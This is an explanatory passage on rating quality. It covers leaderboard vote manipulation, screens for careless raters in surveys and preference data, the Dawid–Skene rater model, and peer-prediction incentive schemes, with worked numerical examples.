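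*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes can be enough to change the rankings at the top. This is a worst case, because the removed votes are the ones that affect the rankings most, and random carelessness would rarely affect exactly those votes. Still, it means that first and second place can be practically tied.

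Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all push in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, each of the three models they tried rose at least four places. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that gaining two or three places took fewer than 2% of all votes.

These simulations used past votes, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists protections Chatbot Arena uses, including limits on votes from one internet address, software that looks for malicious users, and a newer version of reCAPTCHA. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got past the bot checks with an automated script, casting only tie votes to avoid affecting the ranking. Such checks also don't stop real people from voting without reading.

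## Screening for careless raters

A random vote on Chatbot Arena or a careless "like" on Piki looks just like an honest one. Screens for careless raters therefore mostly compare many answers from the same person, or add questions that only an attentive person is likely to get right.

Most of the research on careless answering is about questionnaires, and its terms vary. Careless answering is also called insufficient effort responding, as in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025). *Assessing response quality in surveys* (Piesch and Keusch, 2025), a systematic review, describes inconsistent terms, concepts and ways of constructing the measures, so two studies that both report "straightlining" may have measured different things.

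### Screens that use the ordinary answers

*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026) sorts screens by whether they detect answers that are atypical, too consistent or too inconsistent. Each screen catches only one kind of carelessness, so researchers generally recommend using several.

Response time is the simplest screen. A peer grader who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds to read a 300-word essay, so a course might flag anyone who submits a grade in under a minute. But this could wrongly flag someone who reads 450 words a minute and needs only 40 seconds, and it would miss a careless grader who leaves the page open without reading.

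Rettig and Blom, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, compared response time with a direct attention check in a panel representing the German population. In the text above a question about leaving the European Union, they asked people to click the panel's logo instead of answering, which nobody would do without having read the request. Faster respondents were much less likely to have read it, but a fixed time cutoff would still have systematically flagged fast readers. A course could instead compare each grader's speed with their own usual pace, adjusted for the length of the essay. That would identify graders who start rushing halfway through, but not those who rush from the start.

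The usual measure of long runs is the largest number of identical answers in a row, which is three for the answers 4, 4, 4, 2, 5, 5. A related measure is the standard deviation of a person's answers, which is zero if they are all the same. Neither measure catches random clicking, and both flag attentive people when most items deserve the same answer. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are good, someone who rates 20 of them correctly has a 36% chance of rating them all "good".

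Contradictory pairs are statements that a person shouldn't both agree with. If a form says that the feedback was clear and later that it was confusing, the two answers on a five-point scale should add up to about 6. The contradiction between answers a and b is then

d = |a + b − 6|

Someone who strongly agrees with both a statement and its opposite scores 4, but someone who ticks the middle column for both scores 0 and goes undetected. With several pairs, researchers can calculate the correlation between a person's answers to the statements and to their opposites, which should be close to −1. For pairs of statements that mean nearly the same thing, the correlation should be close to 1. Neither correlation can be calculated for someone who ticks the same column throughout, because their answers don't vary.

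Distance from the typical answer pattern usually means the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of a person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S records how much the answers vary and how they go together. With two questions, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations an answer lies above the average, and r is the correlation between the questions. Suppose people who find a course well organized usually also find it easy to follow, with r = 0.8. Someone one standard deviation above average on both questions has a D² of about 1.1. Someone one above on the first and one below on the second has a D² of 10. Neither answer is unusual, but the combination is.

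This screen misses careless raters who tick answers near the average, and it flags careful raters whose views are unusual. It also works only if most people answer carefully. If most of a class clicked through the form, the screen would flag the careful students.

### Screens that add something to the task

An instructed item tells the rater which answer to choose, for example "select 'disagree' here". With six options, someone clicking at random passes one time in six, or one time in 36 if there are two such items. But the item looks different from the real work, so a rater who is skimming may notice it, obey it and go back to skimming. Hidden phrases that expose AI use work in a similar way.

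Test items such as reCAPTCHA's control words and Stack Overflow's review audits have a known right answer, but raters aren't told which items are tests. Questionnaires use absurd statements for the same purpose, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". Attentive people sometimes get these wrong because they overthink them or take them as exaggeration. Rettig and Blom also point out that such items contradict the usual assurance that there are no right or wrong answers. Some people deliberately fail instructed items, which tell them which answer to choose, although explaining better why the items are included improves compliance.

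Repeated items need no right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, imagine a rater who compares chatbot replies, attends to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Even an attentive rater may not remember or hold exactly the same preference the second time, so the model has them guess with probability δ. The two answers to a repeated pair then match with probability

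1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater matches 95% of the time, a rater who attends to half of the pairs matches 72.5% of the time, and one who always tosses a coin matches 50% of the time. A developer who repeats ten pairs and flags anyone with fewer than eight matches would catch about 95% of the coin-tossers and 55% of the half-attentive raters, and would wrongly flag about 1% of the attentive ones.

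Checking a rater's answers against an expert's is much less effective when the choice is close. Suppose an attentive rater and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring reply A. They will agree 52% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the two raters apart with the usual error rates would take nearly 4,000 checked pairs. Real data also contain clearer choices, but for three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked pairs per rater. A company that could afford that many expert judgments might as well have the experts do the rating.

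Repeated items do better only if attentive raters have settled preferences. If they don't, δ is close to 1 and attentive raters repeat their own answers about as rarely as raters who answer at random. The model also covers only careless raters who answer at random. Catching someone who always picks the left-hand reply still requires swapping the replies' positions when the item is repeated.

### Testing the screens on known careless answers

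In real data, researchers seldom know who was careless, so Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, told some people to be careless. In two experiments, 698 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing an officer candidate and then rated his personality on 60 statements. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully throughout, carelessly for the last third, or carelessly throughout. In two more experiments, 962 paid online workers described their own personalities twice. Everyone answered carefully the first time, and the researchers told some to answer carelessly the second time.

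The table shows how well each screen separated careless from careful answers. Each number is the probability that the screen ranks a randomly chosen careless set of answers as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Screen | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average response time | 0.85–0.92 | Chance to 0.69 |
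| Longest run of one answer | Chance to 0.70 | Chance to 0.59 |
| Statements with opposite meanings | 0.81–0.90 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Statements with similar meanings | 0.82–0.94 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Random halves of each scale | 0.84–0.93 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Distance from typical answers | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Three absurd statements | 0.76–0.83 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Eight absurd statements | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Eight instructed items | 0.84 | 0.75 |

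The "random halves" screen repeatedly splits the statements about each trait in half and checks whether a person's scores on the two halves correlate. It was one of the most reliable screens that needed no extra questions. Response time worked well for detecting people who rushed through the whole questionnaire, but averaging it hid those who rushed only at the end.

A course or company also has to decide how many attentive people it is willing to flag. If it accepts 5%, it catches this share of careless people:

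| Screen | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three absurd statements | 47% | 12–35% |
| Eight absurd statements | 95% | 58% |
| Eight instructed items | 69% | 54% |
| All effective time and pattern screens combined | 72–100% | 51–100% |

Goldammer and colleagues conclude that the older advice to use at most three absurd statements no longer holds. They recommend at least eight, but acknowledge that this many could annoy people answering a short questionnaire and make them more careless.

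The combined screens probably work less well than the results suggest. The researchers fitted each combination of up to 14 measures to about 240 sets of answers and describe no test on new data. With that many measures, luck can help a formula separate the two groups perfectly. They also used the careful people's answers to define the typical answers from which they calculated distance, which isn't possible in a course unless the careful people have already been identified.

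Long runs of identical answers may be more useful than the table suggests. The conscripts were told to finish quickly without getting caught, so they had a reason to vary their answers. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, Denison and Wiernik's response to an earlier study of the same kind, raises the point that careless behavior varies. People who were careless of their own accord did show long runs in *More than just noise* (2026), where the longest run averaged 15 answers among those who failed an instructed item and 9 among those who passed. At a gate that never checks anyone, such as Piki's, careless people have even less reason to hide a run.

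### When each person gives only one or two ratings

Goldammer and colleagues had 60 answers per person, but many access gates collect only one or two. That is too few to check for long runs of identical answers or correlations between pairs of answers. With a single rating, distance from typical answers is just distance from the average, so this check mainly finds people who disagree with the other raters.

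Screening with repeated items also takes many ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, and say that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. That means about 190 to 400 ratings per person, and a student who grades five essays gives too few. Course evaluation forms are better suited to screening because they contain more statements. Donche, Chauliac and colleagues (2025), in *Careless responding in online student learning surveys*, use four indices that they say researchers can calculate for most such surveys.

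For a single rating, we are left with response time and added checks. One comparison with an obvious answer catches only half of those who toss a coin, but it can still show how common carelessness is. If a share c of people toss coins and attentive people fail with probability e, the overall failure rate is

f = c/2 + (1 − c)e

If 6% of people fail a check, and attentive people fail it 1% of the time while people who guess fail it half the time, then about 10% of people are guessing. A platform could use this estimate to test whether a new layout makes people more careful, without knowing which individuals were careless.

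Another solution is to attach a checkable question to each item people rate. In *A Human-Centered Framework for Ensuring Reliability on Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Alonso, Marshall and Najork (2013) asked paid workers which Twitter posts were interesting. Agreement was very poor, so they added two questions that required workers to at least scan each post: how many hashtags it contained, and whether it named a person.

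Removing workers who got less than 95% of the added questions right didn't improve agreement. In one test, Krippendorff's alpha for "interesting" was 0.157 with all 20 workers and 0.145 with the best 14. The researchers conclude that the workers weren't to blame. That conclusion goes a bit far, since someone can count hashtags correctly and then guess whether the post is interesting.

But a later change supports their conclusion. When they replaced "interesting" with six more specific descriptions, agreement on news posts rose to 0.38 for "worthless" and 0.31 for "important news", though it stayed low for the other descriptions and for posts in general. The original question seems to have caused at least some of the disagreement.

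### Base rates and false flags

Even a fairly good screen flags many attentive people when carelessness is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, and a screen catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 careless people and 45 attentive ones, so 36% of the people flagged were attentive.

If π is the share of careless raters, s the share of them that the screen catches and f the share of attentive people it flags, then

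attentive share of those flagged = (1 − π)f / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The answer depends heavily on π, and *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* (2025) cites rates of careless responding from 1% to 50%. The same screen would give these results:

| Careless raters per 1,000 | Careless people caught | Attentive people flagged | Attentive share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
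| 10 | 8 | 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

A course therefore can't take a screen's accuracy from one study and assume that the people it flags are probably careless.

Some attentive raters are also more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Time limits flag experts who need only a glance, and distance from the average flags people with minority opinions. Suppose 90 of the 900 attentive raters share an unusual view, and all 45 false flags fall on them. Removing everyone flagged would halve that group while removing only 5% of all attentive raters.

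People reading in a second language may misread an instruction or an absurd statement, much as visitors from outside English-speaking countries failed reCAPTCHA's control words more often. Comprehension questions have a similar problem, since passing them is related to education, according to Rettig and Blom. In their study, attention differed by age, gender, education and device, so they expect that removing inattentive people would bias the sample. They recommend shortening the text so that more people read it.

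### Excluding, down-weighting and asking again

Survey researchers most often exclude flagged raters, which here would mean dropping all 125. We could instead weight their ratings by the probability that a flagged rater is attentive, which is 0.36 in the example. Another option is to ask them to try again and exclude only those who fail a second check, which might also catch 80% of careless people and flag 5% of attentive ones.

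| What happens to flagged raters | Attentive people excluded | Careless share of the remaining weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 10% |
| Excluded | 45 | 2.3% |
| Weighted at 0.36 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Asked again | 2 | 3.9% |

The figures that make asking again look like a good compromise assume that errors on the two checks are unrelated. But a second-language reader who misunderstood one instruction may well misunderstand the next. A careless rater may start reading after failing the first check, which would make asking again work better than the table suggests, or may read only the checks and pass the second while still rating carelessly.

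Surveys rarely ask people to retry. Rettig and Blom suggest that researchers may fear angering people by making them feel caught. Asking again is easier at a gate, because the person still wants access. With reCAPTCHA, most people who failed passed on a second try. When the rating is an opinion, however, the second request should test whether the person has read the item, because asking them to change an unusual answer would only produce agreement.

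### When people have no settled opinion

Raters may contradict themselves even when they have read every word. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question again months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. A required rating can produce more of them if it has no "don't know" option.

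Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets of people's ratings of AI conversations and prompts. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

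The researchers classed 25 of the cases, including the greeting, as non-attitudes. They classed 14, including the Kanye answer, as preferences that people had made up on the spot, perhaps by thinking first about balance and later about evasiveness. But they inferred this from the conversations' topics, without asking the raters. Someone who moved the slider without looking could also have rated the greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

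They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. This is decent evidence that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, though people can pay attention to one item and not the next. A developer could compare each rater's consistency on clear and contested questions. Someone who contradicts themselves only on contested questions is probably undecided, while someone who also contradicts themselves about whether a string of random letters answers a question is probably careless.

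The distinction matters when inconsistent raters tend to rate higher or lower than the others. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. The more consistent half rated them about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

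This shows that filtering can change safety data a lot, but not that it makes the data better. In the appendix, the researchers describe drawing five annotators at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Removing the more consistent annotators therefore also changed many labels, and the test doesn't show which labels were right. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

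The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. The researchers grouped the requests into themes and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe requests. A careful rater who gives the mild ones 20 and the severe ones 80 would score about 1 and look inconsistent. A rater who ignores severity, giving 80 to everything about drugs and 20 to everything about privacy, would score 0 and look perfectly consistent. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove some of the raters who best distinguish mild requests from severe ones.

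Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering or weighting by such measures improves reward models. They also found that age, politics and personality explained very little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Making care worth the effort

Checks can also give people a reason to be careful in the first place. Let C be the cost of taking care, p₀ the chance of failing a check without care, p₁ the chance of failing it with care, and L the penalty. Care pays when

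C < (p₀ − p₁)L

Suppose a student must grade five essays, one of which is a test essay, and grading them carefully takes an hour longer than clicking through them. In the earlier essay-grading example, someone who gave every essay an 8 failed a test essay 40% of the time, and an attentive grader failed 20% of the time. Care then adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of passing. For careful grading to save the student time overall, the penalty for failing would have to take more than 60/0.2 = 300 minutes, much longer than grading five more essays.

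A clearer test essay allows a smaller penalty. If careless graders fail it 90% of the time and attentive ones 5%, a penalty of about 71 minutes is enough. But if the course puts the test essay in only one student's pile out of ten, the penalty must rise to 706 minutes, or nearly 12 hours. Rare checks with harsh penalties are hard on honest people, because one in 20 attentive students who get the test essay would still fail it and receive the full penalty.

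The calculation should also include skimming. Suppose the test essay answers the wrong question entirely. A student can spot that by skimming each essay for a minute, then give the others an 8. Reading carefully would not improve the student's chance of passing any further, so no penalty would make the extra effort worthwhile.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reach similar conclusions about test items for preference data. These "golden questions" should have a near-certain answer and look just like the other items. To find them, they suggest picking the pairs where a reward model is most confident that one reply is better. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. However, raters who disagree with the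 model then fail the test, so its mistakes can carry over into the new data. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the questions.

They tried this with 90 paid raters, who chose the safer of two chatbot replies in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the raters got golden questions as checks, and the other half got the same pairs with an added instruction saying which reply to pick.

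| | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Raters who failed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good from bad raters slightly better, but the evidence is weak. With seven pairs, one extra mistake lowers a person's accuracy by 14 points, so the 4-point advantage is less than a third of a mistake per person. The instruction in at least one instructed item was also to pick the more harmful reply, which contradicted the task. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made people more careful.

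According to the theory behind the experiment, adding more golden questions has limited benefits because raters can adjust their effort. If they always made the same effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But raters who know the pass mark can reduce their effort until they are just above it, where passing depends on luck. The company's loss from being unable to observe their effort then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

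Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 25 to 100 questions would then cut the loss by about 75%, compared with 58% under pass or fail. Gates are usually pass or fail. A course can instead count grading accuracy toward a student's own grade, as Piech and colleagues' best model does slightly.

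## Estimating rater accuracy without known answers

We can use golden questions only if someone already knows the answers. When several people rate the same items, we can also estimate each person's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another.

Suppose three people label the same 20 chatbot replies as good or bad. A agrees with B on 14 of them and with C on 14, but B and C agree with each other on only 12. This suggests that A is the most accurate. If people make their errors independently, and each is equally accurate on good and bad replies, then two people who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ agree with probability g, where

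2g − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three people, there are three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. The solution is 95% for A and 72% each for B and C.

The equations have a second solution, with A right 5% of the time and B and C each right 28% of the time. This is because the three people would agree with one another just as often if they all swapped "good" and "bad" in every rating. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that people are right more often than not.

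### The Dawid–Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) described a general method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method is a rater model, which is a statistical model that estimates each rater's accuracy and bias together with the true answers.

Each rater j has a table of probabilities θⱼ(k, l), the chance that j answers l when the truth is k. For example, a rater who calls 10% of good replies bad has θⱼ(good, bad) = 0.1. π(k) is the share of items whose true answer is k, and qᵢ(k) is the current estimate of the chance that item i's true answer is k.

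1. Take the majority vote on each item as its true answer.
2. Estimate the raters' tables and the share of each answer:
   θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that j answered l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items j rated)
   π(k) = average of qᵢ(k) over all items
3. Re-estimate the true answers, where yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on item i:
   qᵢ(k) ∝ π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)
   The sign ∝ means that we scale the results so that they add up to 1 for each item.
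4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change.

Here are the 20 replies again, grouped by how the three people labeled them:

| A | B | C | Replies | Chance of being good, after one round | Chance of being good, at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | good | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| good | good | bad | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| good | bad | good | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| bad | good | good | 1 | 64% | 28% |
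| good | bad | bad | 1 | 36% | 72% |
| bad | good | bad | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| bad | bad | good | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| bad | bad | bad | 5 | 1% | 1% |

The majority calls ten replies good and ten bad. A matches the majority on nine of each, and B and C on eight of each, so A's table starts with 90% accuracy and the other two with 80%. Now take the reply that only A called good. Step 3 gives

good: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018
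bad: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032

The chance that the reply is good is 0.018 / 0.050, or 36%. The majority's rating is still more likely to be right, but by a smaller margin, so in the next round B and C get less credit for having outvoted A. The chance that the reply is good passes 50% in the fourth round and settles at 72%. The estimated accuracies settle at the 95% and 72% we got from the equations.

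By the end, A's label is the most likely answer for all 20 replies. The labels from B and C only helped identify A as the most accurate of the three, and even that conclusion is uncertain with so few replies.

Keeping probabilities between rounds matters. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) analyzes a variant that settles on one answer per item in each round. If we always picked the likelier answer here, the method would stop after one round with the majority's answers, because no answer would have changed by then.

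### How much each vote counts

For yes/no questions, step 3 amounts to a weighted vote. Suppose the two answers are equally common and each rater is right with probability p whichever one is true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each rater's vote counts

log(p / (1 − p))

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the general form for any number of answers. With natural logarithms, someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five people with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.03, so the more accurate rater narrowly outweighs them. When all five disagree with that rater, the rater is right 54% of the time. Adding a sixth person with 60% accuracy would make the group outweigh the rater. Someone who guesses at random between two answers has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually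 wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

Full tables also correct for bias. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three raters choose category 1, but the model puts its probability at only 11%. This is partly because category 1 applies to only 20% of items, and partly because the two raters who chose it often do so wrongly (40% and 30% of the time), while the third rarely misses it. Passonneau and Carpenter also show that someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time, whatever the truth, has no effect on the result.

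### Whether it beats a majority vote

The method helps when raters differ in accuracy. If they are all equally accurate, every vote has the same weight and the method gives the same answers as a majority vote. If the final estimates for the 20 replies are right, we would expect the majority vote to be right 90% of the time and the model 95%.

The difference can be much larger when most raters are careless. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most raters are spammers. As more people vote, the error of the Dawid–Skene method shrinks exponentially, while a majority vote never becomes reliable. But the paper also finds that the Dawid–Skene method is more sensitive than a majority vote to wrong assumptions about how people make errors.

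Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to labels of word meanings, with up to 25 online workers per sentence. Most of the labels had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much. But the certainty is calculated from a model that assumes people's errors are independent, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

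That assumption often fails because some items are harder than others. In a collection of names that one of the two researchers had helped to label, annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. Some extensions therefore also estimate each item's difficulty, which can improve accuracy noticeably. Others use raters' tables to identify spammers and remove them. Both kinds still have to infer who is accurate from agreement among raters.

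### When the default answer becomes the truth

Suppose an app asks five people to rate each of 100 replies, with "good" already selected. Eighty of the replies are good. Three people never change the default, and the other two read every reply and are right 90% of the time.

The default wins every majority vote, so step 1 takes all 100 replies to be good. An attentive rater calls 72 of the good replies good, and 2 of the bad ones, which makes 74 in total. The method then estimates

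| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people who leave the default | 80% | 100% |
| Two attentive people | 90% | 74% |

Later rounds don't correct this, because the estimated share of bad replies is now zero and step 3 multiplies by it every time. The more uniform the answers, the higher such models estimate the workers' accuracy to be. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that if all workers give the same answer to M tasks, its model estimates their accuracy at (M + 2)/(M + 3), or 99% for 100 tasks. The paper's remedy is to give workers a score of zero when their estimates are that extreme. This would also penalize honest people whose items really were all alike.

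If at least three people were attentive, a different starting point could make the method work, because answers that never vary carry no information. But suppose the app instead preselects whatever an AI model suggests, and the suggestion is right 80% of the time. The three people who leave the suggestion in place then give varying answers and always agree, as three perfectly accurate people would. The two attentive people match the suggestion 74% of the time, so the table above stays the same, and no starting point helps.

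*SURF* (2020) applies the Dawid–Skene method in a similar setting, where busy users of a product respond to a classifier's labels. It treats the classifier as one more user and assumes that the classifier and the users all report independently, which is wrong if users in a hurry let the classifier's label stand.

### Other ways it fails

Required ratings often provide too few answers per person to estimate accuracy well. On a scale from 0 to 10, a full table of how often a rater gives each score for each true score contains 110 separate probabilities, and a student who grades five essays gives only five answers. This is why models for numeric grades, such as Piech and colleagues', are much simpler. Even a single accuracy figure takes many ratings to estimate precisely. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate that someone who gets 80 of 100 known items right has a true accuracy between about 74%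 and 86%, so the weight of that person's vote could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.82.

Shared misconceptions have the same effect as a preselected suggestion. If four of five astronomy learners share the misconception about winter, the model will rate those four as accurate on the questions that depend on it and the fifth as a poor grader. Friends who agree on their answers in advance also look accurate. A lone saboteur who always gives the wrong answer does no harm, because the model learns to reverse that person's answers. But if saboteurs are the majority, the model settles on the swapped solution and reverses the honest answers.

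On matters of taste, the method can treat a minority's preferences as errors, just as test items can. If 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two chatbot replies and 40% always prefer the longer one, the model treats the shorter reply as the true answer and estimates the minority's accuracy at 0%. It then counts each vote for the longer reply as evidence for the shorter one.

### What expert labels repair

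A small set of expert labels can show which raters are accurate. Suppose experts label 20 good and 20 bad replies that all five people in the app have rated. The three who always leave "good" in place get every bad reply wrong. Their tables now show that their answers don't depend on the reply, so their votes get no weight. If both attentive people call another reply bad, the estimated chance that it is bad is 95%.

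The app's developers should estimate the tables from the expert-labeled replies and then keep the tables fixed. If they instead add 40 expert labels to thousands of others and start from the majority vote, the other replies can shift the estimates back toward the default.

Expert labels don't make people's errors independent, though. In the version with AI suggestions, the labels would correctly show that the three careless people are each right 80% of the time, but the model would still count three copies of one suggestion as three opinions. If good and bad replies are equally common, the two attentive people are right 95% of the time when they both reject a suggestion, but the model would calculate only a 56% chance that they are right. To correct this, the developers would have to notice that the three careless people make the same mistakes and count their ratings as one.

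### Rewarding informative agreement

Peer prediction tries to make raters more careful, which estimating their accuracy afterward doesn't do. It rewards them according to how their answers relate to other people's, without using known answers.

Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other doesn't work well, because they can all answer "good" without reading anything. It also discourages them from using what they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but is more likely to be rewarded for writing "lynx", because they expect others to see only a lynx.

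*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solved the problem of empty agreement for yes/no ratings by subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule simply. Two people earn a point if they agree on an item they both rated, and lose a point if one person's answer on a second item matches the other's answer on a third. They don't know in advance which shared item will be scored for agreement.

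Suppose again that 80% of replies are good and attentive people are right 90% of the time. Half the replies are long, and length is unrelated to quality.

| What both people do | Agree on the shared item | Agree on unrelated items | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
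| Answer "good" if the reply is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The average score is observed agreement minus chance agreement, the numerator of Cohen's kappa. A rater who always answers "good" scores zero on average, as intended, but one who judges replies by their length scores more than twice as high as one who reads them.

A rater's score also depends on who they are paired with. An attentive rater paired with someone who always answers "good" scores zero on average. If three of the attentive rater's four possible partners do this, the rater's average score is 0.05 instead of 0.20. The rule therefore gives raters the least incentive to be careful when most people are careless.

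### What the theorems assume

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own behavior while everyone else rates honestly. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that

- each item is either good or bad, and people who make an effort are right at least half the time
- people who make no effort do no better than guessing
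- everyone rates several similar items, and errors on them are independent
- people care only about their expected reward

The last assumption rules out a student who wants a rival to fail. It also fits pass-or-fail gates poorly, because a rater who has reached the pass mark has no use for extra points.

With more than two possible answers, the simple rule also requires that one rater's answer make every different answer less likely from another rater. Grades break this condition, because a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 4 should also expect more 5s from others. Shnayder and colleagues confirmed that grades on a large course platform don't satisfy it. Their version of the rule also rewards pairs of different answers that tend to go together. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer must then know which answers are positively correlated. With enough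 ratings, the designer can estimate this from the data.

Judging by length gets around the theorems because it takes no effort but gives answers that vary from item to item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study rules that use only people's reports, without knowing how their impressions are distributed. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that honest rating earns the largest reward if people can also see features that take little effort to judge, such as an essay's length or grammar.

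Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend checking a random share of ratings against a trusted grader and giving a fixed reward for the rest. Honesty is then each student's best strategy whatever the others do. They prove that this system needs fewer trusted grades than a large set of peer-prediction rules would need to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful because a strong enough incentive would require so many of them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class. Instructors therefore have little reason to use peer prediction if teaching assistants can grade some of the essays.

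### Tests with real people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues) tested an older form of peer prediction with 1,988 online workers. Small groups played a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and then told a clown which kind it was. Under one payment rule, players would earn an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's.

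Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% ended with everyone honest. Two-thirds of the players who got a flat $0.90 were honest in every round. A different rule paid $0.15 if everyone gave the same answer and an average of $0.50 for honesty, but none of those games settled on honesty.

The game didn't test the subtraction rule, which would have paid nothing for always claiming M&M's. It also favored flat pay, because honesty took no effort. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that players saw only the payoffs, and nobody told them that honesty would pay if the others were honest too.

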